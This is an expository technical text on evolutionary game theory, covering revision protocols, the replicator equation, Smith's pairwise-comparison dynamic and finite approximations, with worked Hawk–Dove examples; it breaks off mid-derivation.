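# Replicator and pairwise-comparison dynamics in population games: revision protocols, well-posedness and finite approximations

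## Population games, revision protocols and the two approximations

A population game models many people, animals or firms choosing from the same list of options, where the payoff of an option depends on how many of the others have taken it. Commuting is the standard example. A single driver has almost no effect on traffic, and it doesn't matter which driver takes which road, but the delay on every road depends on how the drivers as a whole are spread over the network. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, lists economics, computer science, biology and sociology among the fields that use such models. Researchers usually want to know where the population ends up if its members reconsider their choices from time to time.

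Evolutionary game theory studies that movement, and it began with biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the idea of a strategy that resists invasion by mutants became widely known through a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price. In 1978, Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation, a differential equation for the shares of competing types. The field also has an older root in game theory itself. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) recall that John Nash, in an unpublished part of his thesis, sketched a "mass action" approach to his equilibrium concept, in which large populations replace a few perfect reasoners. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) still starts from that approach in the form used by most current work, where an equation for the whole population follows from a rule for how individual players switch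 strategies.

### States, payoffs and equilibrium

Let S = {1, …, n} be the set of strategies, and let x_i be the share of players who use strategy i. The vector x = (x_1, …, x_n) is the population state. Its entries are non-negative and add up to one, so the possible states form a line segment with two strategies and a triangle with three. The game is a continuous map F that assigns a payoff F_i(x) to each strategy i at each state x, so a player's payoff depends only on their strategy and the current state.

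In the most common case, players meet in random pairs and play a two-player game with payoff matrix A, where A_ij is what an i-player earns against a j-player. Average payoffs are then F(x) = Ax, which is linear in x. The general definition of F also allows nonlinear payoffs, such as those in traffic, where delays stay nearly flat until a road fills up and then climb steeply.

A state x is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by switching alone, that is, if F_i(x) ≥ F_j(x) for every j whenever x_i > 0. Every population game has at least one such state. The general proof uses a fixed-point theorem, and Sandholm cautions that assuming players are at equilibrium is least convincing in games where proving that an equilibrium exists requires such a theorem. A model of how players adjust can then support the equilibrium prediction or undermine it.

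### The Hawk–Dove game

A game with two strategies is enough to illustrate most of the concepts. In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, and a Dove retreats from any attack. An injury reduces an animal's payoff by C. Two Hawks therefore get (V − C)/2 each on average, a Hawk takes all of V from a Dove, and two Doves share it. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs are as follows.

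| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

Since the two shares add up to one, a single number describes the state. Let x be the share of Hawks. A Hawk earns F_H = −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average and a Dove earns F_D = 1 − x, so

F_H − F_D = 1 − 2x.

Hawks earn more than Doves when they are in the minority and less when they are in the majority. The only Nash equilibrium is x = 1/2. A population of Doves is not an equilibrium because a lone Hawk would earn 2 while everyone else earns 1, nor is a population of Hawks, because a lone Dove would earn 0 while everyone else earns −1. At the equilibrium each player earns 1/2, half of what each would earn if all were Doves.

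People seem to find this sort of equilibrium. In a laboratory experiment summarised by the Mercatus Center, subjects played a Hawk–Dove game in continuous time for 120 seconds per period. When everyone was in one population, play came close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When the same subjects were split into two populations, play moved towards a very unequal equilibrium in pure strategies. We cannot tell from the one-population result which rule the subjects followed, because with only two strategies, any rule that moves players towards the better one pushes x towards 1/2.

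### How players revise

The dynamics rest on two assumptions, which Sandholm calls inertia and myopia. Inertia means that players reconsider their strategies only occasionally. Myopia means that when they do, they respond to current payoffs without forecasting what others will do next. The assumptions support each other, since a strategy that has a high payoff now will probably still have one a little later if few players are switching.

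A revision protocol φ specifies the rate φ_ij(x) at which a player who uses strategy i switches to j when the population state is x. A rate of 0.6 means a chance of about 0.6 per cent during a hundredth of a unit of time. In most protocols the state affects these rates mainly through current payoffs, but protocols differ a good deal in what players must know. Some require players to know only one payoff, while those that compare two strategies require two. Others use the average payoff in the population, which few players would know unless somebody published it.

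Each player has an independent random alarm clock. The time between rings is exponentially distributed with rate R, so it averages 1/R. When the clock of a player using strategy i rings, the player switches to j with probability φ_ij(x)/R and otherwise stays with i. R must be at least the total switch rate out of any strategy, because otherwise the switch probabilities could add up to more than one.

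When waiting times are exponential, the time a player has left to wait has the same distribution however long the player has already waited. The current population state therefore contains all the information useful for predicting future states, even without a record of when each player last revised. Exponential waiting times are a modelling choice. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) studies pairwise comparison with waits that consist of several consecutive exponential stages, which makes a player who has just revised unlikely to revise again immediately.

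### Deriving the mean dynamic

Take N players in state x and look at a short interval of length dt. There are N x_j players with strategy j. Their clocks ring at rate R, so about N x_j R dt of them get a chance to revise, and a fraction φ_ji(x)/R of those move to strategy i. The product is N x_j φ_ji(x) dt, in which R has cancelled. Summing over j gives the expected number of arrivals at i. The same count for the N x_i players who start at i gives N x_i Σ_j φ_ij(x) dt expected departures. Subtract departures from arrivals, then divide by N to get shares and by dt to get a rate:

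ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j φ_ji(x) − x_i Σ_j φ_ij(x).

This is the mean dynamic, where the dot denotes the time derivative. The first term is the inflow into strategy i, with each switch rate weighted by the share of the strategy that players are leaving. The second is the outflow, which depends on the share of i itself. The terms with j = i appear in both sums and cancel. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) derive the same equation in *Mean Dynamics*, but they count every reviser as leaving the old strategy, including those who return to it immediately.

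The formula keeps the population state in the simplex. Every departure from one strategy is an arrival at another, so the changes sum to zero and the shares still sum to one. If x_i = 0, the outflow from strategy i is zero, so x_i cannot become negative.

For Hawk–Dove the equation reduces to ẋ = (1 − x)φ_DH − xφ_HD. Suppose 200 of 1,000 players are Hawks. Then x = 0.2 and a Hawk earns 0.6 more than a Dove. Suppose also that each Dove switches at a rate equal to that gain and that Hawks do not switch. With R = 1, about 8 of the 800 Doves revise during dt = 0.01 and each switches with probability 0.6, so the expected number of new Hawks is 4.8. With R = 2, about 16 Doves revise and each switches with probability 0.3, which again gives 4.8. The share of Hawks grows by 0.0048 during dt, so ẋ = 0.48. The formula gives the same value, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.48.

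Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, derive the right-hand side of the differential equation from individual switches. One switch moves the state by 1/N in each of two coordinates. They multiply the expected jump at the next revision by the number of revisions per unit of time, and the result equals the right-hand side exactly for any N. The equation therefore gives the correct expected direction and speed at each state, but omits the random variation around them.

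At a rest point, where ẋ = 0, only the expected change in the population state is zero. Individual players may keep switching strategies, as long as expected arrivals at each strategy balance expected departures.

### Finitely many players, finitely many strategies

The phrase "finite approximation" has two meanings in this literature, and they concern different numbers.

One is the number of players, N. Any actual population is finite, and its state moves by random jumps on a grid, which in Hawk–Dove has N + 1 points from 0 to 1. This random path is the finite-population process. The mean dynamic is its limit as N grows, and the approximation error is how far a population of a given size is likely to stray from that smooth curve. When Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm ran a two-strategy coordination game with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 players, larger populations stayed closer to the curve.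 In the simulations in Grassi's *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026), the error shrank in proportion to N^(−1/2), so a hundred times as many players cut it by a factor of ten.

Small populations also differ from the limit for a reason unrelated to chance. Sandholm and Staudigl (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that a player who meets everyone else does not meet himself, which shifts payoffs by an amount of order 1/N. In the Hawk–Dove game, this moves the point where Hawks and Doves earn the same from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/N, or six Hawks in a population of ten. But if each player also accounts for how his own switch changes the state, a Hawk in that population would gain by turning Dove, and the population settles at five of each. These details matter with ten players, but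 with 10,000 they move the balance by only one player.

The other number is n, the number of strategies. When the strategy set S is a continuum, as with prices, effort levels or departure times, the population is described by a probability measure μ on S instead of a list of shares. In a continuous version of Hawk–Dove, each player chooses a number s between 0 and 1 and plays Hawk with probability s. If m is the average of s in the population, strategy s earns 1 − m + s(1 − 2m), so any distribution with m = 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium. The mean dynamic is now an equation for a whole distribution, which a computer generally cannot solve directly. *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games* (Anderson, 2025) studies the usual remedy, which is to pick n strategies from the continuum, restrict the game and the protocol to them, and solve n ordinary differential equations. With n = 11, the players could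 choose s = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With n = 2, only 0 and 1 remain, which gives the original game. This finite-strategy approximation is deterministic, and the question is whether its solutions stay close to those of the equation on the continuum.

The two approximations run in opposite directions. The infinite population is a convenient approximation to the real, finite one, while the finite grid of strategies is a convenient approximation to the continuum in the model.

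The two approximations can be combined, as in a computer simulation of finitely many traders who set prices on a grid. The distance between such a simulation and the continuum equation is at most the sum of two errors, one from the finite number of players and one from the grid. Refining the grid alone may not help much. With a thousand players and a thousand grid points, each strategy has one player on average, which is too few for the law of large numbers to be of much use for individual strategies.

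### Lipschitz conditions, unique solutions and distances

Every result about these errors uses three technical notions. First, a function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple K of the change in its input. The payoff gap 1 − 2x in Hawk–Dove is Lipschitz with K = 2, so a change of 0.01 in the share of Hawks changes the gap by 0.02. Requiring a protocol to be Lipschitz rules out players whose behaviour changes abruptly when payoffs change only slightly.

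Its main use is to guarantee that the mean dynamic has exactly one solution from each starting state. Without this guarantee, the equation may give no definite prediction. Sandholm gives the example of a coordination game in which players always switch to a best response. At the mixed equilibrium, all strategies have the same payoff. One solution starting there stays forever, others leave at once for a state where everyone plays the same strategy, and others leave after a delay. The error of an approximation means little if it is unclear which solution to measure it against.

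The Lipschitz constant K of the equation's right-hand side also limits how fast errors grow. Two solutions that start δ apart are at most δe^(KT) apart after time T. With K = 1, the factor e^(KT) is 2.7 at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 10. This is a worst case; Hawk–Dove solutions that approach 1/2 from both sides, for example, end up closer together than they began. But because the factor grows with T, most guarantees cover a fixed stretch of time.

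Measuring an error requires a distance between population states. With finitely many strategies, any ordinary distance between vectors works, but on a continuum the choice matters. Suppose everybody in one population plays s = 0.50 and everybody in another plays s = 0.51. The total variation norm ignores how close strategies are to each other, so it puts these populations 2 apart, the maximum. The bounded-Lipschitz metric takes closeness into account and puts them 0.01 apart. A population spread evenly over all s from 0 to 1 is also at total variation distance 2 from any population on a grid, however fine, so we need a distance that takes closeness into account to show that finer grids give better approximations.

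### The order of work

The analysis of a particular game starts with the revision protocol, because imitation and pairwise comparison give different equations for the same game. The next steps are to derive the mean dynamic from the protocol and check the Lipschitz conditions under which it has a unique solution. Bounding the error from finitely many players or finitely many strategies, over a fixed span of time, makes sense only after checking these conditions.

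A small error up to time T does not determine how the finite population behaves in the long run. If every switch in the Hawk–Dove game has a positive rate, however small, a finite population will eventually consist entirely of Hawks, although the mean dynamic may stay close to 1/2 forever. Approximating a continuum of strategies by a finite grid raises a similar difficulty. Anderson constructs a game in which every finite grid leads to equilibrium, while the population with the full continuum of strategies remains stuck away from equilibrium.

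## Imitation rules that produce the replicator equation

Under an imitation rule, a player whose clock rings meets another player at random and then decides whether to copy that player's strategy. Common strategies turn up in these meetings more often than rare ones, so the switch rate from i to j contains the factor x_j. Several different rules of this kind have the same mean dynamic, the replicator equation:

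ẋ_i = x_i(F_i − F̄).

Here F_i is short for F_i(x), and F̄ = Σ_j x_j F_j is the average payoff in the population. The percentage growth rate of a strategy's share, ẋ_i/x_i, equals the strategy's payoff minus the average.

Taylor and Jonker (1978) used the replicator equation to describe natural selection, with payoffs standing for reproductive success. The interpretation as imitation came later. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, trace the name to a 1983 paper by Schuster and Sigmund, and note that the equation had appeared even earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

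### Copying in proportion to the gain

In 1992, Helbing, in *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, derived the equation from encounters between individuals. His general model also lets people avoid each other's behaviour or compromise on a third one, and the replicator equation emerges once only imitation remains. A player with strategy i who meets a j-player copies at a rate equal to the gain F_j − F_i if the gain is positive, and otherwise stays with i. Writing [a]_+ for the larger of a and 0, the switch rate is

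φ_ij = x_j[F_j − F_i]_+.

This rule is known as pairwise proportional imitation. Inserting it into the mean dynamic gives

ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j x_i[F_i − F_j]_+ − x_i Σ_j x_j[F_j − F_i]_+
 = x_i Σ_j x_j([F_i − F_j]_+ − [F_j − F_i]_+).

The bracket has the form [a]_+ − [−a]_+ with a = F_i − F_j. If a is positive, the first term is a and the second is zero. If a is negative, the first is zero and the second is −a, and subtracting −a leaves a again. So [a]_+ − [−a]_+ = a in every case, and

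ẋ_i = x_i Σ_j x_j(F_i − F_j) = x_i(F_i − F̄),

because the shares x_j add up to one.

In the Hawk–Dove population with 200 Hawks among 1,000 players, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.8. A Dove meets a Hawk with probability 0.2 and then copies it at rate 0.6, the difference in their payoffs, so each Dove switches at rate 0.12. Since Doves make up 0.8 of the population, the share of Hawks grows at rate 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096. This is a fifth of the 0.48 in the earlier calculation, where every revising Dove considered switching to Hawk.

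### Copying success and leaving a poor payoff

Two other rules use only one payoff. Under imitation of success, the player copies more readily the more the other player earns:

φ_ij = x_j(K + F_j).

The constant K is large enough to keep the rate K + F_i positive. The inflow into i is Σ_j x_j x_i(K + F_i) = x_i(K + F_i), and the outflow is x_i Σ_j x_j(K + F_j) = x_i(K + F̄). Subtracting the outflow from the inflow cancels K and leaves x_i(F_i − F̄).

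Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, the player copies more readily the less he earns himself, whatever the other player earns:

φ_ij = x_j(K − F_i).

Now K must exceed every payoff. The inflow is x_i(K − F̄), the outflow is x_i(K − F_i), and the difference is again x_i(F_i − F̄).

The three rules have the same net effect but involve different amounts of switching. The table gives the flows at x = 0.2 in Hawk–Dove, as shares of the population per unit of time, with K = 3 for the two rules that use K.

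| Rule | Doves turning Hawk | Hawks turning Dove | Net growth of Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Imitation of success | 0.704 | 0.608 | 0.096 |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 0.352 | 0.256 | 0.096 |

Under the two single-payoff rules, many Hawks switch to Dove even though Doves earn less, and switching continues when all payoffs are equal. The extra switching leaves the mean dynamic unchanged but adds noise in a finite population.

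### What players must observe

Pairwise proportional imitation requires a player to know his own payoff and the strategy and payoff of the player he meets. For imitation of success, he needs to know only the other player's strategy and payoff. For imitation driven by dissatisfaction, he needs to know his own payoff and the other player's strategy.

Players don't need to know the average payoff to follow any of these rules, although it appears in the equation. They don't need to know the population shares either, since random meetings expose them to each strategy in proportion to its share. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, study a broad class of imitation rules in which players also lack global information.

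The single-payoff rules require a suitable K, and choosing it takes some idea of how high or low payoffs can go. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) avoids this problem by scaling payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A player then copies with probability equal to the observed payoff, which amounts to K = 0.

In practice, a player may see the result of a single encounter instead of an expected payoff. At x = 0.2, a Hawk earns 2 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, while a Dove earns 1 or 0 with the same probabilities. A Dove who compares single results with a Hawk copies at an average rate of 0.96, and a Hawk who compares with a Dove copies at an average rate of 0.36. The difference, 0.6, equals the gap in expected payoffs because [a]_+ − [−a]_+ = a for every difference a between two results, and therefore also on average. Some players copy a worse strategy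 by chance, but the mean dynamic is still the replicator equation.

Schlag (1998), in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, gives a reason why players might use this rule. He considers individuals who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs and can observe one other individual between choices. He looks for rules with limited memory that raise expected payoffs whatever the payoff distributions are. He finds that the best of these rules is to copy someone who did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. If everyone uses it, the replicator equation approximates the population's behaviour.

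Sandholm traces the general method of building dynamics from revision protocols to Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, and to Weibull's 1995 book, though Helbing's derivation is older. Players who imitate better performers observed at random follow the replicator equation only if their probability of copying rises linearly with the payoff gain. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* omits this condition when it summarises the 1996 result. If players copied every better performer at the same rate, the size of the gain would not matter, and the equation would be different. Perception errors can produce the linear relationship. If players copy whenever the gain looks positive, and their errors are spread evenly over a wide enough interval around zero, the probability of copying is a linear function of the true gain.

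### Unused strategies stay unused

The replicator equation has the factor x_i on its right-hand side. Integrating ẋ_i/x_i = F_i − F̄ from time 0 to t gives

x_i(t) = x_i(0) · exp(∫₀ᵗ (F_i − F̄) ds).

If x_i(0) = 0, then x_i stays at zero however much strategy i would earn, because imitating agents cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses. If x_i(0) > 0, then x_i remains positive at every finite time, because payoffs are bounded and the exponential never reaches zero. The set of strategies in use therefore never changes, although some shares may shrink towards zero.

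At a rest point, x_i(F_i − F̄) = 0 for every i, so all strategies in use earn the same payoff. Every Nash equilibrium has this property. But the condition does not depend on the payoffs of unused strategies, so the equation can also have rest points that are not Nash equilibria. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian Game Dynamics*, call all these rest points restricted equilibria, because each is a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies in use. The three rest points of Hawk–Dove are the Nash equilibrium x = 1/2 and the states x = 0 and x = 1, where the unused strategy would earn more.

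A solution that starts with every strategy in use cannot converge to such a false equilibrium, so if it converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy i earns more than the average. By continuity, it earns at least some c > 0 more than the average at all nearby states. As long as a solution with x_i > 0 stays nearby, x_i grows at least as fast as e^(ct), so the solution cannot converge to that point. Hofbauer and Sigmund include this result in what they call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory.

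### Strictly dominated strategies vanish

Strategy j strictly dominates strategy i if F_j(x) > F_i(x) at every state x. To see what happens to i, take the growth rates of the two strategies and subtract one from the other. The average payoff cancels:

d/dt ln(x_i/x_j) = (F_i − F̄) − (F_j − F̄) = F_i − F_j.

Payoffs are continuous and the set of population states is closed and bounded, so the gap F_j − F_i has a smallest value c, and c is positive. The logarithm falls at a rate of at least c, which gives

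x_i(t)/x_j(t) ≤ (x_i(0)/x_j(0)) · e^(−ct).

Since x_j cannot exceed one, x_i tends to zero. This holds even if the population never converges, as in games where the other shares cycle forever. It requires x_j(0) > 0, because if nobody uses the dominating strategy at the start, nobody ever will, and the dominated strategy may survive.

A dominated strategy can take a long time to die out. With two strategies and a constant payoff gap of 0.1, its share of the population takes about 92 time units to fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent.

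The same method works when no single strategy dominates i but some mixture does. Suppose that choosing each strategy j with probability p_j always earns more on average than choosing i. Then ln x_i − Σ_j p_j ln x_j decreases at a rate of at least some constant c > 0, so x_i again tends to zero if every strategy is in use initially.

### Hawk–Dove over time

With two strategies, F_1 − F̄ = (1 − x)(F_1 − F_2), where x is the share of strategy 1. The replicator equation becomes ẋ = x(1 − x)(F_1 − F_2), the form that Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, use for all two-strategy games. For Hawk–Dove it is

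ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

At x = 0.1 the speed is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. The speed peaks at about 0.096 near x = 0.21, then falls as the payoff gap closes.

This equation has an exact solution. Partial fractions give

1/(x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)) = 1/x − 1/(1 − x) + 4/(1 − 2x),

and the integral of the right-hand side is ln u, with u = x(1 − x)/(1 − 2x)². So u grows exactly like e^t. At x = 0.01, u is about 0.0103, and at x = 0.45 it is 24.75. The ratio is 2,401, so the population needs ln 2,401, or about 7.8 time units, to go from 1 per cent Hawks to 45 per cent.

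Hawks take about 2.6 of these units to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 10 per cent. A Hawk earns much more than a Dove during this time, but few Doves meet a Hawk to imitate. Starting at 0.1 per cent instead adds another 2.3 units, and if there are no Hawks at the start, none ever appear. Smith's rule has no such delay because players also consider strategies they have not seen anyone use.

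### Nonlinear responses to the gain

The linear response to payoff gains is a strong assumption. People may ignore small gains, or react about as strongly to a large gain as to a very large one. Yoshioka (2024), in *Generalized replicator dynamics based on mean-field pairwise comparison dynamic*, replaces the gain by a function C of it. With finitely many strategies, the switch rate becomes

φ_ij = x_j C(F_j − F_i).

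C is zero when the gain is zero or negative and strictly increasing when the gain is positive. Despite the title, this is an imitation rule as the term is used here, because players draw candidates from the population.

Yoshioka studies four forms, each with a parameter q. The power form is a^q, with q ≥ 1 because smaller powers have infinite slope at zero, which violates the Lipschitz condition. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary replicator equation. The other three are the logarithmic form ln(1 + qa), the positive exponential e^(qa) − 1 and the negative exponential 1 − e^(−qa). Only the negative exponential has an upper limit, which keeps the copying rate bounded however large the gain a is.

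In Hawk–Dove, the share x of Hawks grows at rate x(1 − x)C(1 − 2x) when x is below 1/2. The next table compares speeds far from equilibrium and near it.

| C(a) | speed at x = 0.1 | speed at x = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| a (replicator) | 0.072 | 0.0248 |
| a² | 0.058 | 0.0025 |
| ln(1 + a) | 0.053 | 0.0236 |
| e^a − 1 | 0.110 | 0.0260 |
| 1 − e^(−a) | 0.050 | 0.0236 |

The quadratic form is noticeably slower than the replicator equation near equilibrium, where gains are small and squaring makes them smaller. Going from 1 to 45 per cent Hawks takes about 22 time units with a², compared with 7.8 for the replicator equation.

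To find out which properties survive, let D(a) = C(a) − C(−a). The mean dynamic is then

ẋ_i = x_i Σ_j x_j D(F_i − F_j).

D is strictly increasing and D(0) = 0. The factor x_i remains, so unused strategies stay unused. The rest points are also the same. At a rest point, the sum must be zero for every strategy in use. For the one with the highest payoff, no term is negative, so every term must be zero, and all strategies in use earn the same payoff.

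Strictly dominated strategies still vanish. If k strictly dominates i, then D(F_i − F_j) is smaller than D(F_k − F_j) for every j, so i always has a lower growth rate than k. As before, the gap between the growth rates has a positive minimum, so x_i/x_k tends to zero.

However, the average payoff no longer determines whether a strategy grows, and the ratio of two shares can depend on the payoffs of other strategies. The proof for strategies dominated by a mixture fails because it requires growth rates to be linear in payoffs. For the same reason, chance variation in single encounters no longer averages out, so comparing single results can lead to a different equation from comparing expected payoffs.

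These arguments depend only on D, so they also apply to some rules under which players occasionally copy someone who earns less. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) includes a sigmoid response, an S-shaped function of the payoff difference. For the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−a)), D(a) = tanh(a/2) is strictly increasing, and the same three properties hold.

Yoshioka also connects these equations to players who look ahead, maximising discounted future payoffs minus a cost of switching, which is higher for rarer strategies and infinite for unused ones. As the discount rate rises, players care less about the future and their behaviour approaches the generalised replicator equation. In the numerical experiments, a tenfold increase in the discount rate reduced the difference between the two population densities about tenfold, although in one game the algorithm failed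 to converge at low discount rates.

### When meetings are not random

All the rules so far assume that a player considers strategy j with probability x_j. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) show in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* how much the elimination of dominated strategies depends on this assumption.

In one of their examples, a player who meets someone with his own strategy learns little from it and tries again. With at most two tries, an i-player considers j with probability x_j + x_i x_j = x_j(1 + x_i). Suppose strategy 1 always earns 1, strategy 2 always earns 0.8, and players copy at a rate equal to the payoff of the strategy they consider. The flow from 2 to 1 is x_1x_2(1 + x_2), and the flow from 1 to 2 is 0.8x_1x_2(1 + x_1). The flows are equal at x_2 = 1/3, so a third of the population ends up with a strategy that always earns 20 per cent less. Players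 of the common strategy are more likely to need a second try, which gives them another chance to consider the rare one. With up to m tries, the worse strategy survives whenever its payoff is more than 1/m of the better one's.

In a game with two strategies, if players copy only those who earn more, nobody switches from the dominant strategy to the dominated one, so the dominated strategy dies out. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that in larger games where the population cycles, an advantage for rare strategies can keep a dominated strategy alive even when players compare payoffs this way.

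In *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) let players compare themselves more often with users of similar strategies, as when a driver looks at other driving routes before considering the train. The share of a strategy that does well overall can then fall because similar strategies do better, so growth rates no longer follow the order of payoffs. Strictly dominated strategies still disappear, and if all strategies are in use at the start, any limit of the solution is still a Nash equilibrium. How quickly a dominated strategy disappears depends on whether the strategy that dominates it is similar to it.

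## Pairwise-comparison rules: Smith's rule and impartial protocols

A player who imitates can only adopt a strategy that someone else already uses. Many real choices are less restricted. For example, a commuter with a map can consider a road that none of her colleagues takes. Under a pairwise-comparison protocol, a player with a chance to revise picks a candidate strategy without regard to how many people use it, and switches only if its payoff is higher than that of her current strategy.

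### Sign preservation and impartiality

The defining condition of the class is sign preservation:

φ_ij(x) > 0 exactly when F_j(x) > F_i(x).

Players switch at a positive rate to every strategy with a higher payoff than their current one, and never to one with an equal or lower payoff. Pairwise proportional imitation meets this condition except when nobody uses the better strategy j, because the rate of switching from i to j, x_j[F_j − F_i]_+, is then zero.

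Perception errors violate sign preservation in a different way. In *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium*, Smith and Watling (2016) study drivers who misjudge travel costs. In their example, three units of traffic choose between two routes with costs 5 + x_1²/2 and 10 + x_2²/4, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts of traffic. Route 1 has the lower cost even if everybody takes it, so all drivers end up there under sign preservation. With the error parameter set to 1, about 15 per cent of drivers are still on route 2 when traffic settles, although its cost is about 1.8 higher.

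A pairwise-comparison protocol is impartial if the current strategy affects the switch rate only through its payoff:

φ_ij = φ_j(F_j − F_i).

The function φ_j may differ between candidate strategies. Drivers might respond twice as strongly to a gain from taking the motorway as to the same gain from taking a back road. But two drivers whose current journeys are equally slow must switch to the motorway at the same rate, whichever roads they are using now.

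Kara and Martins (2021), in *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates*, give an example that is not impartial. Firms operate machines with a part that eventually fails, and each firm reconsiders its supplier only when the part needs replacing. A simple rule of this kind is

φ_ij = r_i[F_j − F_i]_+,

where r_i is the failure rate of parts from supplier i. If one supplier's parts last six months on average and another's last two years, their customers reconsider at rates of 2 and 0.5 per year. Two firms with the same payoff and the same better alternative then switch at different rates. The rule still preserves signs, since no firm moves to a supplier that pays it less.

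Impartiality matters mainly for stability, including convergence in monotone games. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, uses it to show that populations return to any regular evolutionarily stable state after a small disturbance. Roughly, in such a state any small group of deviators earns less than the rest.

### Smith's rule and its origin in traffic

The simplest impartial protocol sets the switch rate equal to the gain:

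φ_ij = [F_j − F_i]_+.

Smith proposed the rule for drivers in 1984, in *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*. Game theorists call the resulting equation the Smith dynamic, while some transport researchers call it the proportional-switch adjustment process.

*A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control* (Smith and Mounce, 2011) describes three uses Smith had in mind for the model. He wanted to find out whether a given traffic equilibrium is stable, since an unstable one is unlikely to last. If there are several equilibria, the model should show which one traffic reaches from a given starting point. It should also help planners move traffic from one equilibrium to a better one, perhaps by changing the signals temporarily.

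If all drivers on the slower of two routes switched to the other overnight, traffic would often swing back and forth between them. Smith therefore based the formula on the assumption that only some drivers switch each day. Their number should increase with the traffic on the slower route and with the difference in travel costs, and the simplest quantity that does so is the product of the two. A driver's payoff is minus the travel cost, so in the notation of population games this product is x_i[F_j − F_i]_+. Smith and Mounce acknowledge that the true rate of adjustment is uncertain and call for empirical studies of it.

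With any number of strategies, the mean dynamic is

ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j[F_i − F_j]_+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F_i]_+.

The inflow from j has weight x_j and the outflow to j has weight x_i, so the positive parts do not combine into a simple difference. They do in the replicator equation, because under imitation both flows have weight x_i x_j.

To compare the two rules directly, write both as

φ_ij = λ_j[F_j − F_i]_+,

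where λ_j says how often strategy j comes up as a candidate. Setting λ_j = x_j gives pairwise proportional imitation, and setting λ_j = 1 for every j gives Smith's rule. Players respond to a gain in exactly the same way under both, so the only difference lies in how they come across candidates. If players draw from a list of n strategies with equal probability, then λ_j = 1/n, which slows Smith's dynamic by a factor of n but leaves its path unchanged. The distribution λ is called the reference measure. It is fixed for pairwise comparison, while for imitation it is the population state itself.

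The list of strategies needs care because Smith's rule treats each entry as a separate option. Smith and Mounce discuss an anomaly that He and colleagues pointed out in 2010. Suppose that drivers take road 1 or 2 to a bridge and then road 3 or 4 into town, so there are four routes. Roads 1 and 2 are equally fast, but road 3 is a minute slower than road 4. If 60 drivers take roads 1 and 3, and 20 take roads 2 and 3, each of these 80 drivers has two better routes, one using road 1 and the other road 2. Both save one minute, so the drivers split evenly between them. As a result, more drivers move from road 1 to road 2 than the other way, even though nobody had a reason to switch between those roads. Smith and Mounce avoid this by letting drivers decide again at each junction, comparing only the roads that leave it.

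### Why every rest point is a Nash equilibrium

A dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity if its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game. The replicator equation does not satisfy this property because it has additional rest points, but every sign-preserving protocol generates a dynamic that does, in every population game. The proof uses only the mean dynamic, in which ẋ_i is the inflow into strategy i minus the outflow.

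Suppose x is a Nash equilibrium. Every strategy in use then earns the highest available payoff, so φ_ij = 0 whenever x_i > 0, by sign preservation. All flows between strategies are therefore zero, so ẋ = 0.

For the converse, suppose ẋ = 0, and let k be a strategy with the highest payoff at x, whether or not it is in use.

1. No strategy pays more than k, so φ_kj = 0 for every j. Nobody leaves k.
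2. Since ẋ_k = 0 and the outflow from k is zero, the inflow Σ_j x_j φ_jk must be zero as well.
3. No term in this sum is negative, so each term x_j φ_jk is zero.
4. If some strategy j in use earned less than k, sign preservation would make φ_jk positive, and x_j φ_jk would be positive too. This contradicts step 3.

Every strategy in use therefore earns as much as k, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

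The argument fails at step 4 for proportional imitation, because φ_jk is zero if nobody uses k. The proof does not use impartiality, so the result also covers the firms that replace their parts at different rates. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (Zusai, 2019) extends equilibrium stationarity to populations whose members have different payoff functions.

At a rest point of a sign-preserving protocol, individual players stop moving too, unlike under imitation of success.

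Away from equilibrium, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow. Each switch from i to j replaces a payoff F_i by a higher payoff F_j, so

Σ_i F_i ẋ_i = Σ_i Σ_j x_i φ_ij(F_j − F_i) ≥ 0,

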